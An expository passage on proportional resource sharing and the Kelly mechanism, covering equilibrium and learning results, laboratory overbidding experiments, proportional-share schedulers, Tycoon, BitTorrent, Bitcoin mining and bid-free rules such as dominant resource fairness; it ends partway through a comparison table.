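Ben Mazziane and colleagues study valuations that arise when a network owner divides bandwidth among smaller operators. Operator i has N_i users and serves one at a time, at a speed proportional to the operator's bandwidth. It wants to be proportionally fair to its users, so it maximises the sum of the logarithms of their data rates. Doubling the operator's bandwidth doubles every user's rate, which adds the same amount, log 2, for each user. The operator's valuation is therefore

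v_i(x_i) = N_i · log x_i + a constant that doesn't depend on the bids.

An operator with such a valuation never drops out, because having no bandwidth would be infinitely bad. The three-quarters guarantee does not apply to these operators, since it assumes that a share of zero is worth zero.

To show that there is only one equilibrium, Ben Mazziane and colleagues use a condition that Rosen introduced in 1965. There must be positive weights r_i such that, for any two different sets of bids b and b′,

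sum over i of r_i · (b_i′ − b_i) · (g_i(b′) − g_i(b)) < 0.

Under this condition, slopes on the whole go down when bids go up. Two equilibria in which no bid is at a limit would violate it, because all slopes would be zero at both. Testing the condition normally involves an n × n matrix for every set of bids, but Ben Mazziane and colleagues show that it holds if a single function of the shares stays below 1. With logarithmic valuations and weights of 1/N_i, this function is at most (x_1² + … + x_n²)², which is below 1 unless one agent has everything. Their proof allows for budgets and minimum bids.

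They then prove convergence results for agents who all use the same rule.

| Rule | Main condition | What converges |
|---|---|---|
| Online gradient descent | The step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares do not | The bids |
| Dual averaging | Step sizes are fixed in advance, in proportion to 1/√T for T rounds | The average distance from equilibrium, measured by the slopes |
| Best response | The minimum bid is high enough | The bids, with errors shrinking by at least a constant factor each round |

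The condition for gradient descent narrowly rules out the usual step size of 1/√t, but it allows 1/t. Agents may scale their steps differently. The result for dual averaging builds on *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions* (Mertikopoulos and Zhou, 2016), which proves that this type of rule leads to equilibria that meet a stability condition, even if agents estimate their slopes with random errors.

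The theorem on dual averaging gives a very loose bound. With ten agents, 100 users each, bids between 1 and 400, and 3,000 rounds, it allows an average distance of about 180. By comparison, the distance is only about 0.1 if every agent bids 10% too little. For the same ten agents, the theorem on best responses requires a minimum bid of about 16, yet best responses converged in simulations with a minimum bid of 1. Ben Mazziane and colleagues say the required minimum falls in proportion to 1/n, but their formula gives the slower rate of 1/√n.

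The next table shows how many rounds ten agents needed in the simulations to come within 0.00001 of their best responses. In the last column, each agent's N_i is 10 lower than the previous agent's, down to a minimum of 1.

| Rule | Identical agents | Different agents |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 7 | 8 |
| Gradient descent, shrinking steps | 19 | 533 |
| Gradient descent, fixed steps | 240 | 185 |
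| Dual averaging, fixed steps | 311 | 253 |
| Dual averaging, shrinking steps | Not within 3,000 | Not within 3,000 |

Best response was the fastest rule and also earned the highest average payoffs. It needed 15 rounds with two identical agents but only 6 with twenty. The formula for the best response explains this:

b_i = (−B + √(B² + 4 · N_i · B))/2.

An agent with a logarithmic valuation always bids slightly more when the others do, so it doesn't overshoot. If n identical agents of this kind are all off by the same small amount near the equilibrium, each round divides that error by n + 1. Ten such agents therefore reduce the error elevenfold per round, while for ten agents with linear valuations it grows fourfold. Best response succeeds in these simulations because the valuations are logarithmic, and it doesn't always succeed in other Kelly mechanisms.

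Ben Mazziane and colleagues also simulated populations that mix two rules, and many did not appear to reach equilibrium. When nine of ten agents used best response and the tenth used gradient descent or dual averaging, the tenth agent's bids kept oscillating, and its payoff repeatedly fell well below the equilibrium level. Mixtures of gradient descent and dual averaging converged only when at least 20% of the agents used each rule. Some other mixtures seemed to settle at payoffs slightly different from those at equilibrium. Their bids were probably still changing, because under all these rules bids can stop changing only at an equilibrium.

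The failures had little effect on average payoffs. On a scale from 0 to 1, these ranged from 0.64 to 0.67 across all mixtures, compared with 0.655 at equilibrium. No theory yet covers mixed populations with logarithmic valuations. For linear valuations, the result of Even-Dar and colleagues covers any mixture of no-regret rules, but not agents who use best response.

### Proportional response

When agents bid tokens on several resources, best responses can also cycle. Proportional response is a simpler rule for this setting. Each agent divides its budget B_i in proportion to the value it got from each resource in the last round:

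b_ij(t+1) = B_i · w_ij · x_ij(t) / (agent i's total value in round t).

Here w_ij is agent i's value for the whole of resource j. If the bids stop changing, w_ij/p_j must be the same for every resource the agent bids on. This is the condition for a price taker, because the rule leaves out the agent's own effect on prices.

In the earlier example, two agents with opposite preferences each have one token and value their favourite machine at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. If both start by splitting their tokens evenly, they reach the Nash equilibrium bids of 0.9 and 0.1 after one round, but they keep changing their bids. The ratio between each agent's two bids grows ninefold every round, and welfare rises from 1.64 towards its maximum of 1.8.

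Cheung and colleagues adapt the rule to bids in money. With one resource and enough money, each agent bids what its last share was worth to it, v_i · x_i(t). In the example with valuations x and x/2, agent 1's share goes from 1/2 to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, and approaches the whole unit. The shares again pass through their Nash equilibrium values as they move toward the price-taking outcome.

The rule converges because each round is a step towards the minimum of one convex function, which for a single resource is

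F = p · log p − p − (b_1 · log v_1 + … + b_n · log v_n).

The slope of F with respect to b_i is log(p/v_i), which is zero when the price equals the agent's value per unit. Mirror descent, a standard optimisation method, here multiplies each bid by e raised to minus this slope, which equals v_i/p. The new bid is v_i · b_i/p = v_i · x_i, the proportional response. Cheung and colleagues prove that the bids converge for any number of resources, with or without binding budgets, and that the gap between F and its minimum shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. According to *Proportional Dynamics in Exchange Economies* (2019), Birnbaum, Devanur and Xiao had already interpreted the token version as mirror descent in 2011.

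Agents using proportional response don't need to choose a step size. By contrast, a seller who raises the prices of resources in excess demand and lowers the others may never find the equilibrium, even with linear valuations (*Proportional Dynamics in Linear Fisher Markets with Auto-bidding*, 2024). *Dynamics of Distributed Updating in Fisher Markets* (Cheung, Cole and Tao, 2018) shows that a damped version of proportional response reduces errors by a constant factor per round for many curved valuations. *Proportional Response Dynamics in Gross Substitutes Markets* (Cheung, Cole and Tao, 2025) generalises proportional response to all valuations for which a higher price for one resource never reduces demand for another.

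However, an agent with a large share has good reason not to follow the rule. In the money version, for instance, agent 1, acting as a price taker, ends up with the whole unit and could gain a lot by bidding less. Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras prove that such gains are small if every agent's budget is a small fraction of the price of each resource. If the fraction is 1%, an agent that values what it buys at well above the price can raise its payoff by only about 1%.

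## How do people and running systems behave under proportional sharing?

In laboratory experiments, people usually bid more than the equilibrium amount. Computer systems have divided resources proportionally for decades, but their records rarely include how much users valued their shares, so their outcomes are hard to compare with the welfare theorems.

### Bidding for a prize in the laboratory

In a typical experiment, n students play a Tullock contest for a prize of V. Each pays a bid that is not returned and wins with a probability proportional to that bid. In another version, the students share the prize in the same proportions. For players who care only about their average earnings, both versions are the Kelly mechanism with a valuation of V · x. At equilibrium everyone bids the same amount b and has a share of 1/n, so the price anticipator's condition becomes V · (1 − 1/n) = n · b,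 or

b = V · (n − 1)/n².

Two players competing for $8 should therefore bid $2 each. Millner and Pratt ran this experiment in 1989 and found that people bid significantly more. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) collected 30 lottery experiments with identical players, who overbid significantly in 28 of them. The median excess was 72%, and in some experiments the average player lost money.

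Overbidding gets worse in larger groups. The table uses results from an experiment by Lim and colleagues, as described in Sheremeta's survey. The last column follows from the other three.

| Players | Equilibrium bid as a fraction of the prize | Overbidding | Total bids as a fraction of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 30% | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 61% | 1.21 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 230% | 2.93 |

Simple mistakes can explain this pattern. A confused player who picks a bid at random will bid half of the maximum on average, however many rivals there are, while the equilibrium bid falls as the group grows. Sheremeta tested this explanation with groups of four and a prize of 120, for which the equilibrium bid is 22.5. When players could bid up to 60, they bid 29.3 on average, compared with 30 for random bids. When they could bid only up to 40, they bid 21.0, compared with 20 for random bids. The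 two experiments in the survey without significant overbidding also had low limits on bids. But a higher limit meant that players had more money, which may itself have made them bid more. A later analysis of the same 30 experiments found the most overbidding at intermediate endowments, according to *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024).

A bidding mistake also loses a player only a small fraction of the prize's value. If three players bid the equilibrium amount and the fourth bids twice as much, the fourth player's average earnings fall by less than 4% of the prize.

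Some people also like to win. When Sheremeta asked players to bid for a prize worth nothing, more than 40% of them paid something, and those who bid more for it also tended to bid more when the prize was money. Players may also bid high because they want to earn more than their rivals or because they misjudge probabilities.

### Does sharing the prize help?

When the prize is shared instead of awarded by a random draw, there is no single winner, so misjudged probabilities can't matter and the wish to win should matter less. Players also see exactly what each bid earned them. *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments* (Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy, 2014) compared the two versions in groups of four over 30 rounds. *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) compared them using 144 students in pairs that changed every round.

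| Experiment | Equilibrium bid | Average bid, lottery | Average bid, shared prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues, cost equal to the bid | 15 | 26.2 | 23.0 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues, cost rising with the square of the bid | 15 | 29.0 | 17.7 |
| Cason and colleagues, less random noise | 34.6 | 51.3 | 45.2 |
| Cason and colleagues, more random noise | 31.1 | 46.1 | 42.4 |

The shared prize in the first row is exactly the Kelly mechanism. Players overbid by 53% on average, and a group of four paid 92 for a prize of 80. The median bid was only 17.5, so some very high bids account for much of the excess. Bids were not statistically significantly different from those in the lottery. They fell during the first 15 rounds and then changed little.

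Sharing helped much more when the cost of a bid rose faster than the bid itself. The first row is the better guide to the Kelly mechanism, where a bid of 20 costs twice as much as a bid of 10, not four times as much.

In the experiment by Cason and colleagues, the computer multiplied each player's bid by a random number before dividing the prize, and costs rose with the square of the bid. Judging by their average payoffs, players spent about 23 each on a shared prize of 100 when the random numbers varied less, almost twice the equilibrium amount of 12. In the lottery, where a single winner took the prize, they spent about 30. The players who paid most for a prize of zero also bid more than others when the prize was shared, so sharing the prize doesn't remove whatever drives these people to bid.

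It is uncertain how much of this applies to firms that bid for bandwidth. Firms bid with their own money, often many more times than the students did, and can hire people to calculate the best bid. Sheremeta's survey reports that students bid less when they had earned their starting money than when the experimenter gave it to them.

### What overbidding does to welfare

Researchers who study contests often treat the bids as waste because they are thinking of lobbying or conflict. In the Kelly mechanism, the manager receives the bids, so overbidding reduces welfare only if it changes the shares. When all players value the prize equally and linearly, every division gives the same total welfare. These experiments can therefore test the predicted bids but not the three-quarters welfare guarantee.

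When agents have different valuations, the effect of overbidding depends on who overbids. Agents 1 and 2, who value a share x at x and x/2 respectively, should bid 2/9 and 1/9. If both bid 72% too much, their shares don't change and welfare stays at 0.83, but agent 2 now pays more than its share is worth to it. If only agent 2 overbids by that much, welfare falls to 0.77, and if only agent 1 does, it rises to 0.89.

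Relative bids therefore matter more for welfare than the level of bids, and the theory predicts relative bids better. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, concludes that laboratory experiments support most predictions about how bids respond to changes in the rules or the rivals. For example, weaker players bid less when they face stronger ones, and total bids then fall. This fits the Kelly mechanism, in which total bids at equilibrium fall from 1/2 to 1/3 if agent 2's valuation drops from x to x/2. But bids vary widely between players who should behave identically, and this can move resources to agents who value them less.

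Weak competitors are also more willing to take part when the prize is shared. In an earlier experiment, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010, *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*) found that shared prizes attracted more entrants and produced more total achievement than a single prize. Wider entry is good for a sponsor who wants effort from many people, but a manager who wants the resource to go to those who value it most would prefer that weaker bidders stay out.

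### Schedulers in operating systems

A computer's scheduler decides which program runs next. Under proportional-share scheduling, each program has a weight, which takes the place of a bid, and gets processor time in proportion to it. Software that runs several virtual machines on one computer often uses the same rule, with weights that administrators set as "shares". The scheduler leaves idle programs out of the division, so no processor time is wasted while another program could use it.

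Lottery scheduling, which Carl Waldspurger and William Weihl introduced in 1994, is an easy way to divide processor time proportionally. Each program holds tickets, and the scheduler draws one at random for each time slice. A program with a third of the tickets gets a third of the slices on average. With 100 slices per second, its share is typically off by about 14% in any one second, but by less than 2% over a minute. Other schedulers achieve the same shares without randomness.

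If an administrator sets the weights, users make no strategic choices, and the welfare theorems do not apply. If users set their own weights for free, they have the same reason to exaggerate as banks in the European Central Bank's tenders. Lai points out in *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* that everyone would always ask for the highest weight. A background job would then get as much of the processor as an urgent one.

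Lai simulated ten users whose tasks had value only if finished by a deadline. When users gave each task a weight equal to its value, the system worked well even under heavy load. When everyone chose the highest weight, the value produced fell to zero once the system was overloaded. An average task needed 10 units of work within 75 seconds. If ten users equally share a processor that does one unit per second, such a task takes 100 seconds, so most tasks finish too late and the work on them is wasted.

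Lai then gave users an income of credits that they could save or spend on shares. This restored the value to the level achieved with honest weights. However, the simulated users followed a bidding rule Lai had chosen, under which they spent more on valuable or urgent tasks. The simulation shows that such bids lead to a good allocation, but not that self-interested users would bid that way.

### Tycoon

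Lai and colleagues at HP Labs also built a real market of this kind. The prototype described in *Tycoon* ran on 22 machines in California and England, and sold only processor time because its software could not yet divide memory or disk access. Users deposited credits on a machine and chose how quickly to spend them. The machine treated the spending rate as a bid, recalculated shares every ten seconds, and published total spending. Users who consumed half of their share paid half of their bid.

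The HP team tested the system by rendering frames for a film. One user's job ran alone at 1.1 frames per second. A second user then started a job and bid ten times as much, which should have given the new job 91% of the processor time. The second job rendered 0.9 frames per second and the first rendered 0.2, so the second produced about 82% of the frames. The second job lost more time waiting for the disks, which the market didn't control.

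In another test, two users had the same number of credits and the same spending plan, but one ran jobs constantly and the other only occasionally. When the occasional user started a job after 400 seconds, the constant user had already spent most of their credits, so the occasional user got 75% of the processor instead of the 50% that fixed equal weights would have given. Users therefore had a reason to save their credits for important jobs, even if they never adjusted a bid.

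Tycoon could move resources across the whole cluster in less than 30 seconds, and it slowed typical tasks by less than 5%. These tests show that a proportional market is practical, but they don't measure welfare, because the team counted frames per second and couldn't compare how much a frame was worth to different users. The figure of about 90% of the best possible welfare comes from simulations by Feldman and colleagues, not from Tycoon's users.

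The HP team also wrote that when several users compete, each does best by bidding its true valuation. This is incorrect for the Kelly mechanism, in which agent 1 in the two-agent example bids only 2/9 for a unit it values at 1. Tycoon's bidding software didn't bid true valuations either, but calculated best responses to the other users' bids.

In a 2007 presentation, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, still called Tycoon a research prototype, though it had connected the system to EGEE, a European computing grid. Feldman and colleagues reported that Tycoon was in use at HP Labs, CERN and several EGEE sites in 2008, and attributed this to how easily it could be added to existing proportional-share schedulers. Tycoon did not become a standard way to sell computing, and commercial cloud providers mostly charge posted prices.

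### BitTorrent

BitTorrent distributes large files by having users who are downloading a file also upload pieces of it to one another. Each user's program, called a client, prefers to upload to those who upload the most to it. *Bittorrent is an auction* (Levin, LaCurts and colleagues, 2008) argues that this is an auction, not tit-for-tat as many people had described it. Users bid with their upload speed, and each client gives roughly equal shares of its own upload capacity to the few highest bidders.

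Suppose a client can upload 75 kilobytes per second and serves its four best partners. Five users send it 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 kilobytes per second.

| Speed of upload to the client | Received under the auction | Received under proportional sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 20 | 18.75 | 10 |
| 30 | 18.75 | 15 |
| 40 | 18.75 | 20 |
| 50 | 18.75 | 25 |

Under the auction, the fastest user could cut its upload from 50 to 11 and still receive 18.75. It could then use the other 39 to win places with other clients. A modified client called BitTyrant exploits this. In tests, it gave users with an upload capacity of one megabit per second a median performance gain of 70%. Users who kept the standard client could end up with slower downloads.

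Levin and colleagues proposed that clients divide their upload capacity in proportion to what they receive. In the example, a user who cut its upload from 50 to 11 would receive only 7.4 instead of 25. In experiments, a client they built this way downloaded faster than the standard client and BitTyrant when competing against them.

Upload capacity works much like a token budget here, since spare capacity is worth little to most users while they download, so the theorems about money bids don't apply. The proposed client's rule resembles proportional response. Researchers can measure download speed, unlike most valuations. But faster downloads for one type of client don't show that total welfare rises, because some of the gain may come from slowing other users down, and some users are in more of a hurry than others.

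### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners in effect bid with computing power, since each miner's average reward is proportional to its share of the total. Suppose the reward is R, miner i pays c_i per unit of computing power, and all the miners together run H units. A miner with share x_i stops adding machines when

R · (1 − x_i)/H = c_i.

This is the price anticipator's condition for an agent with a linear valuation of slope R/c_i. Dividing one miner's condition by another's gives

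(1 − x_j)/(1 − x_i) = c_j/c_i.

Since x_i is positive, miner j's share must be larger than 1 − c_j/c_i. Nick Arnosti and Matthew Weinberg derived this bound in *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly*. A miner whose costs are 20% lower than those of another active miner must therefore have more than 20% of all computing power, however many others take part. Against 100 miners with the higher cost, it has about 21%. Similarly, in the worst case for the Kelly mechanism, the one large agent keeps half of the resource against any number of small rivals.

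Arnosti and Weinberg also modeled economies of scale by making each miner's share proportional to its spending raised to a power α above 1. At equilibrium, a miner with share x_i spends α · x_i · (1 − x_i) · R. It loses money if this exceeds its average reward of x_i · R, so every active miner must have a share of at least 1 − 1/α. Even with α = 1.1, at most 11 miners can stay active.

Mining is in fact concentrated. Two mining pools, Foundry USA and AntPool, found roughly half of all Bitcoin blocks in 2024. But their shares are weak evidence for the theory, which is about how much each owner of mining machines invests. A pool combines the machines of many owners, who can move to another pool, and the public record of blocks doesn't show who owns the machines. The model also assumes that miners can adjust their computing power freely, whereas real miners buy machines long before they know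 what the rewards will be worth.

The guarantee of three quarters has little meaning for mining, because the reward is money and its total value is the same whoever gets it. The real cost is the electricity and equipment that miners use up. If n identical miners compete, they spend (n − 1)/n of the reward in total, which is 90% with ten miners and 99% with a hundred. Whether this is wasteful depends on how much the computing power is worth as protection against attacks on the currency. Proof-of-stake systems such as Ethereum avoid most of this expense, because a participant's chance of being chosen depends on how many coins it locks up, which it can later withdraw.

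One could use the ratio formula to estimate costs from shares. If an owner with 10% of all computing power competes with owners whose shares are close to zero, its costs should be about 10% below theirs. The same method gives the slopes of agents' valuations in the Kelly mechanism, since each agent's slope equals p/(1 − x_i) at equilibrium. But estimating valuations this way assumes that the agents are in equilibrium, and given how students bid in the laboratory, that assumption needs separate evidence.

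## How does proportional sharing compare with rules that use no bids?

Money is often impractical among teams of the same company, and tokens require each team to work out how to bid. Several rules instead use agents' reported needs, reported preferences or measured use. A manager who charges nothing needs some other way to stop agents from exaggerating. Some of these rules make honest reports optimal and leave nobody envious, but they often lose more of the total value than the Kelly mechanism does.

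### Dominant resource fairness

Computing jobs usually need several resources in fixed ratios. In *Dominant Resource Fairness*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011) proposed a rule for such jobs. An agent's dominant resource is the one its tasks need most of, as a fraction of the total supply. The rule gives every agent the same fraction of its dominant resource, called the dominant share, and makes this fraction as large as possible.

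Suppose two agents share 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. A task of agent 1 needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so its dominant resource is memory. A task of agent 2 needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, so its dominant resource is processors. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, express each agent's needs relative to its dominant resource, which gives 1/2 and 1 for agent 1, and 1 and 1/6 for agent 2. If d_ir is agent i's relative need for resource r, the dominant share is

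x = 1 / (the largest, over all resources r, of d_1r + … + d_nr).

The relative needs add up to 1.5 for processors and 1.17 for memory, so x = 1/1.5 = 2/3. Agent 1 runs 3 tasks on 3 processors and 12 gigabytes, and agent 2 runs 2 tasks on 6 processors and 2 gigabytes. Four gigabytes stay idle because no processors are left to run more tasks.

The rule assumes that an agent values only the number of tasks it can run, and that it can run fractions of tasks. Under these assumptions, it has four properties:

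- Sharing incentive: every agent does at least as well as it would with 1/n of each resource. Half of the cluster would let the two agents run only 2.25 and 1.5 tasks.
- Envy-freeness: no agent holds more of another's dominant resource than the other does.
- Pareto efficiency: no other division helps one agent without hurting another.
- Truthfulness: no agent can gain by misreporting its needs.

Parkes and colleagues give a short proof that no agent gains by lying when every agent needs some of every resource. Suppose a false report changes the dominant share from x to x′. If x′ is no higher than x, the agent gets no more of its dominant resource than it would by reporting honestly. If x′ is higher, every other agent gets more of every resource, including the one that ran out under honest reports. That leaves less of that resource for the agent that lied, which also needs it. For example,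 if agent 1 claims to need 2 processors per task, the dominant share falls to 1/2, and agent 1 can run 2.25 tasks instead of 3.

Maximising Nash welfare would use the cluster more fully, leaving nothing idle and giving dominant shares of 0.91 and 0.55. But Ghodsi and colleagues show in their talk slides, *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, that agent 2 could then raise its share of the processors to 0.60 by claiming to need 2 gigabytes per task. The trading post avoids this problem, since agents with equal tokens would reach 0.91 and 0.55 at equilibrium. However, they would have to find the right bids, whereas under dominant resource fairness they only have to state their needs.

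### Can users manipulate measured use?

The manager can also measure what each job consumes instead of asking, but users can still exaggerate their needs by wasting resources on purpose. Ghodsi and colleagues report that a search company gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, for instance 80% of the time, and some users ran empty loops to reach the target. At a cloud provider with separate quotas for two types of work, users disguised one type as the other to get around the tighter quota. Under dominant resource fairness, such padding can't increase the number of useful tasks an agent runs.

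A simpler rule, asset fairness, adds up each agent's fractions of all resources and makes these totals equal across agents. Ghodsi and colleagues give an example with 70 processors and 70 gigabytes of memory. Each of agent 1's tasks needs 2 processors and 2 gigabytes, while each of agent 2's needs 1 processor and 2 gigabytes. Agent 1 ends up with 30 processors and 30 gigabytes, so it would be better off with half of the cluster.

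### The price in total welfare

Parkes and colleagues show that dominant resource fairness can waste most of the possible welfare when each agent's value is its dominant share. Their example resembles the earlier one with specialists and generalists, except that each generalist needs equal amounts of all m resources. With 10 resources, 10 specialists and 100 generalists, everyone gets a dominant share of 1/101. Total welfare is 1.09, whereas serving only the specialists would achieve 10. As the number of generalists grows, welfare falls towards 1/m of the maximum.

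They also prove that no rule can guarantee much more than 1/m if it satisfies even one of sharing incentive, envy-freeness or truthfulness. In this example, the sharing incentive limits total welfare to 1.82, just as the fair-share guarantee did earlier, and the trading post again reaches that limit.

In *Fair and Efficient Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*, Bei, Li and Luo (2022) therefore compare rules with the best division that satisfies both the sharing incentive and envy-freeness. They argue that many real systems require fairness, so a manager can't choose the unfair optimum. With two resources, dominant resource fairness loses a factor of up to 2 by this measure. Bei and colleagues designed a rule with the same four properties that loses a factor of at most 3/2. It gives larger shares to agents who need little of their non-dominant resource. They prove that a factor of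 about 1.27 is achievable in large groups. With four or more resources, however, no rule with all four properties has a better worst case than dominant resource fairness. *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (2026) uses the same benchmark.

Parkes and colleagues prove that no truthful rule can combine Pareto efficiency with the sharing incentive if a fraction of a task is worthless. *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance* (2014) objects that this whole approach ignores the arrival and completion of jobs. A job that gets more resources finishes sooner and frees them for others, so a false report can affect completion times in ways that a model with a single division of resources doesn't capture.

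### Discarding resources to make honesty pay

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, designed a truthful rule for a wider class of valuations, the partial allocation mechanism. It works whenever doubling an agent's shares doubles its value, which includes linear valuations over several resources as well as fixed ratios. With equally important agents, the manager follows three steps:

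1. Find the division x* with the highest Nash welfare for the reported valuations. This is the proportionally fair division.
2. For each agent i, find the division that would have the highest Nash welfare among the others if agent i were absent.
3. Give agent i only a fraction f_i of each of its shares in x*, and discard the rest.

The fraction is

f_i = (product of the others' values in x*) / (product of the others' values without agent i).

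Agent i's final value is f_i · v_i(x*), which equals the product of everyone's values in x* divided by a number agent i can't influence. The manager maximises this product for the reported valuations, so agent i does best by reporting honestly. The argument is the same as for the VCG mechanism, with products instead of sums and lost resources instead of payments.

In the earlier case, agent 1 wants only resource 1 and agent 2 values each of the two resources at 0.5. The division with the highest Nash welfare, x*, gives resource 1 to agent 1 and resource 2 to agent 2. Agent 2 keeps all of resource 2, because agent 1 would get nothing more if agent 2 left. Agent 1 keeps only half of resource 1, because agent 2's value would double if agent 1 left. In the Fisher market mechanism, agent 2 gains by reporting almost no value for resource 2, but here it would lose. The lie would halve agent 1's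 value in x*, so agent 2 would keep only half of what it was assigned, for a value of about 0.375 instead of the 0.5 it gets by reporting honestly.

Cole and colleagues prove that every agent gets at least 1/e, or about 37%, of its value in the proportionally fair division. If agent i leaves, it loses 100% of its value, so proportional fairness implies that the others' percentage gains add up to at most 100%. The product of their values rises most if all n − 1 of them gain equally. It then grows by a factor of

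(1 + 1/(n − 1))^(n − 1),

which is 2 for two agents and approaches e as n grows. No truthful rule can guarantee every agent more than (n + 1)/(2n) of its proportionally fair value, which is 75% for two agents and approaches 50% in large groups. The partial allocation mechanism is also envy-free if all valuations are linear or if all agents need resources in fixed ratios.

The worst case for the guarantee is a single resource. With the two agents who value a share x at x and x/2, the proportionally fair division is an equal split. Either agent would get twice as much without the other, so the mechanism gives each only half of its share, or a quarter of the unit. It discards the remaining half of the unit, and welfare is 0.375. An equal split would give welfare of 0.75 and is already truthful, since it doesn't depend on any reports. With many agents, the mechanism discards about 63% of the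 resource for no benefit.

Brânzei and colleagues consider discarding resources unacceptable in many real settings. Discarding is easier to defend when agents have different preferences over several resources, because an equal split would then miss the gains from giving each agent what it wants most.

Cole and colleagues propose a second truthful rule, for linear valuations and resources in high demand. If each agent has one token and p is the market price of a resource in tokens, the rule guarantees each agent a fraction of its proportionally fair value equal to the lowest p/⌈p⌉ across the resources, where ⌈p⌉ is p rounded up to a whole number. A single resource shared by two agents has a price of 2, so both are guaranteed their full proportionally fair value. If the lowest ratio comes from a price of 9.5, every agent gets at least 95% of that value. Cole and colleagues designed the rule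 for cases like Czechoslovakia's privatisation in the early 1990s, when citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. With far more bidders than firms, prices in tokens would be high.

### Protection from heavy users

Agents who share a network switch don't have to report anything, because the switch can see how much each one sends. Under first-come service, packets wait in one queue, so each sender suffers congestion in proportion to its traffic. Shenker, in *Making Greed Work in Networks*, models this with senders who choose their own rates. If sender i uses a fraction r_i of the switch's capacity and all senders together use R, the average number of its packets in the queue is

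c_i = r_i / (1 − R).

The total congestion, R/(1 − R), is the same for any order of service that never leaves the switch idle while packets are waiting, so the order only affects how congestion is divided among senders. Shenker's alternative, Fair Share, gives priority to light users. With two senders, all of the lighter sender's packets go into the top priority class, together with an equal rate of the heavier sender's packets. The heavier sender's other packets wait until the top class is empty. The lighter sender therefore experiences the same congestion as it would if both senders sent at its rate.

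| Rates of senders 1 and 2 | Congestion under first-come service | Congestion under Fair Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.70 | 0.5 and 3.5 | 0.125 and 3.875 |
| 0.10 and 0.85 | 2 and 17 | 0.125 and 18.875 |
| 0.10 and 0.70, with sender 2 under seven names | 0.5 and 3.5 | 0.5 and 3.5 |

Protection also changes how much senders choose to send. Suppose ten senders each value the use of the whole capacity at 4, and each packet in the queue lowers its sender's payoff by 1. Their total payoff is highest, at 1, when they use half the capacity. Under first-come service, part of the congestion from each extra packet falls on the other nine senders. At equilibrium they use 69% of the capacity, and their total payoff is 0.51. Under Fair Share, a sender who goes above the others' rate bears all the extra congestion, so at equilibrium the ten senders use half the capacity.

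Shenker proves that the Fair Share service order always has exactly one equilibrium, that no sender envies another at that equilibrium, and that senders reach it by any reasonable process of trial and error. If senders instead report their preferences and the switch computes this equilibrium for them, each sender does best by reporting honestly. Among service orders under which no sender benefits when another sends more, only Fair Share always leads to a single equilibrium. But no such order guarantees a Pareto-efficient equilibrium when senders have different preferences.

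The protection depends on knowing which names belong to the same user. In the last row of the table, where seven names have equal rates, Fair Share gives the same result as first-come service. Shenker notes that programs already open several connections at once to get more capacity. In simulations, Fair Queueing, a method for real networks based on the same idea, gave light users shorter delays and protected them from misbehaving senders.

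### Sharing a rising cost

*Serial Cost Sharing* (Moulin and Shenker, 1992) applies the same formula to any good that costs more per unit as output grows. Suppose three agents want 1, 2 and 3 units, and producing X units costs X². Agent 1 pays 3, a third of what production would cost if all three agents wanted 1 unit. Agent 2 pays 11, which is the same 3 plus half of the extra cost of going from 3 to 5 units. Agent 3 pays 22, which is the same 11 plus the full cost of the sixth unit.

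Charging everyone the average cost per unit would split the total cost in proportion to use, so the agents would pay 6, 12 and 18. If agent 3 then asked for 5 units instead of 3, agents 1 and 2 would have to pay 8 and 16. Under serial cost sharing, they would still pay 3 and 11.

In *Worst-Case Efficiency Analysis of Queueing Disciplines*, Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden calculate the lowest possible ratio of equilibrium surplus to maximum surplus when the cost is X². Surplus is again the sum of the valuations minus the cost.

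| Number of agents | Average cost (first-come) | Serial cost sharing (Fair Share) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 40 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

Protecting light users therefore helps in large groups but can hurt in small ones. If agent 1 values each unit at 1 and agent 2 values each at 1/2, average-cost pricing maximizes the surplus: agent 1 buys half a unit and agent 2 buys nothing. Under serial cost sharing, they still buy half a unit in total, but agent 2 gets a quarter of it, which lowers the surplus to 75% of the maximum.

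For the same cost function, the Kelly mechanism with elastic supply guarantees about 74% for any number of agents. It charges a price equal to the cost of the last unit, while the other two rules collect only the total cost. Agents therefore have less reason to overuse the resource, but they pay the manager twice what it spends. The manager of a queue could raise congestion in this way only by delaying packets on purpose.

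### The main rules side by side

The guarantees in the next table are measured in different ways. For the money rules, they are fractions of the best social welfare when valuations are concave, and all but VCG's are measured at a Nash equilibrium. For dominant resource fairness, an agent's value is its dominant share, and m is the number of resources. The last two rows give fractions of the best surplus for ten agents when the cost is X². The final column shows welfare for the agents who value a share x at x and x/2, where the maximum is 1.

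| Rule | What agents submit | Money needed | Guarantee | Envy | Honesty optimal | Using several names | Welfare in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional rationing with a cap | Amount wanted | No | 1/n | None | No | Helps | 0.75 |
| Uniform rule | Amount wanted | No | 1/n | None | Yes | Helps | 0.75 |
| Kelly | One bid | Yes | 3/4 | Possible | No | No effect | 0.83 |
| Sanghavi-Hajek | One bid | Yes | 7/8 for two agents | Possible | No | Merging helps | 0.88 |
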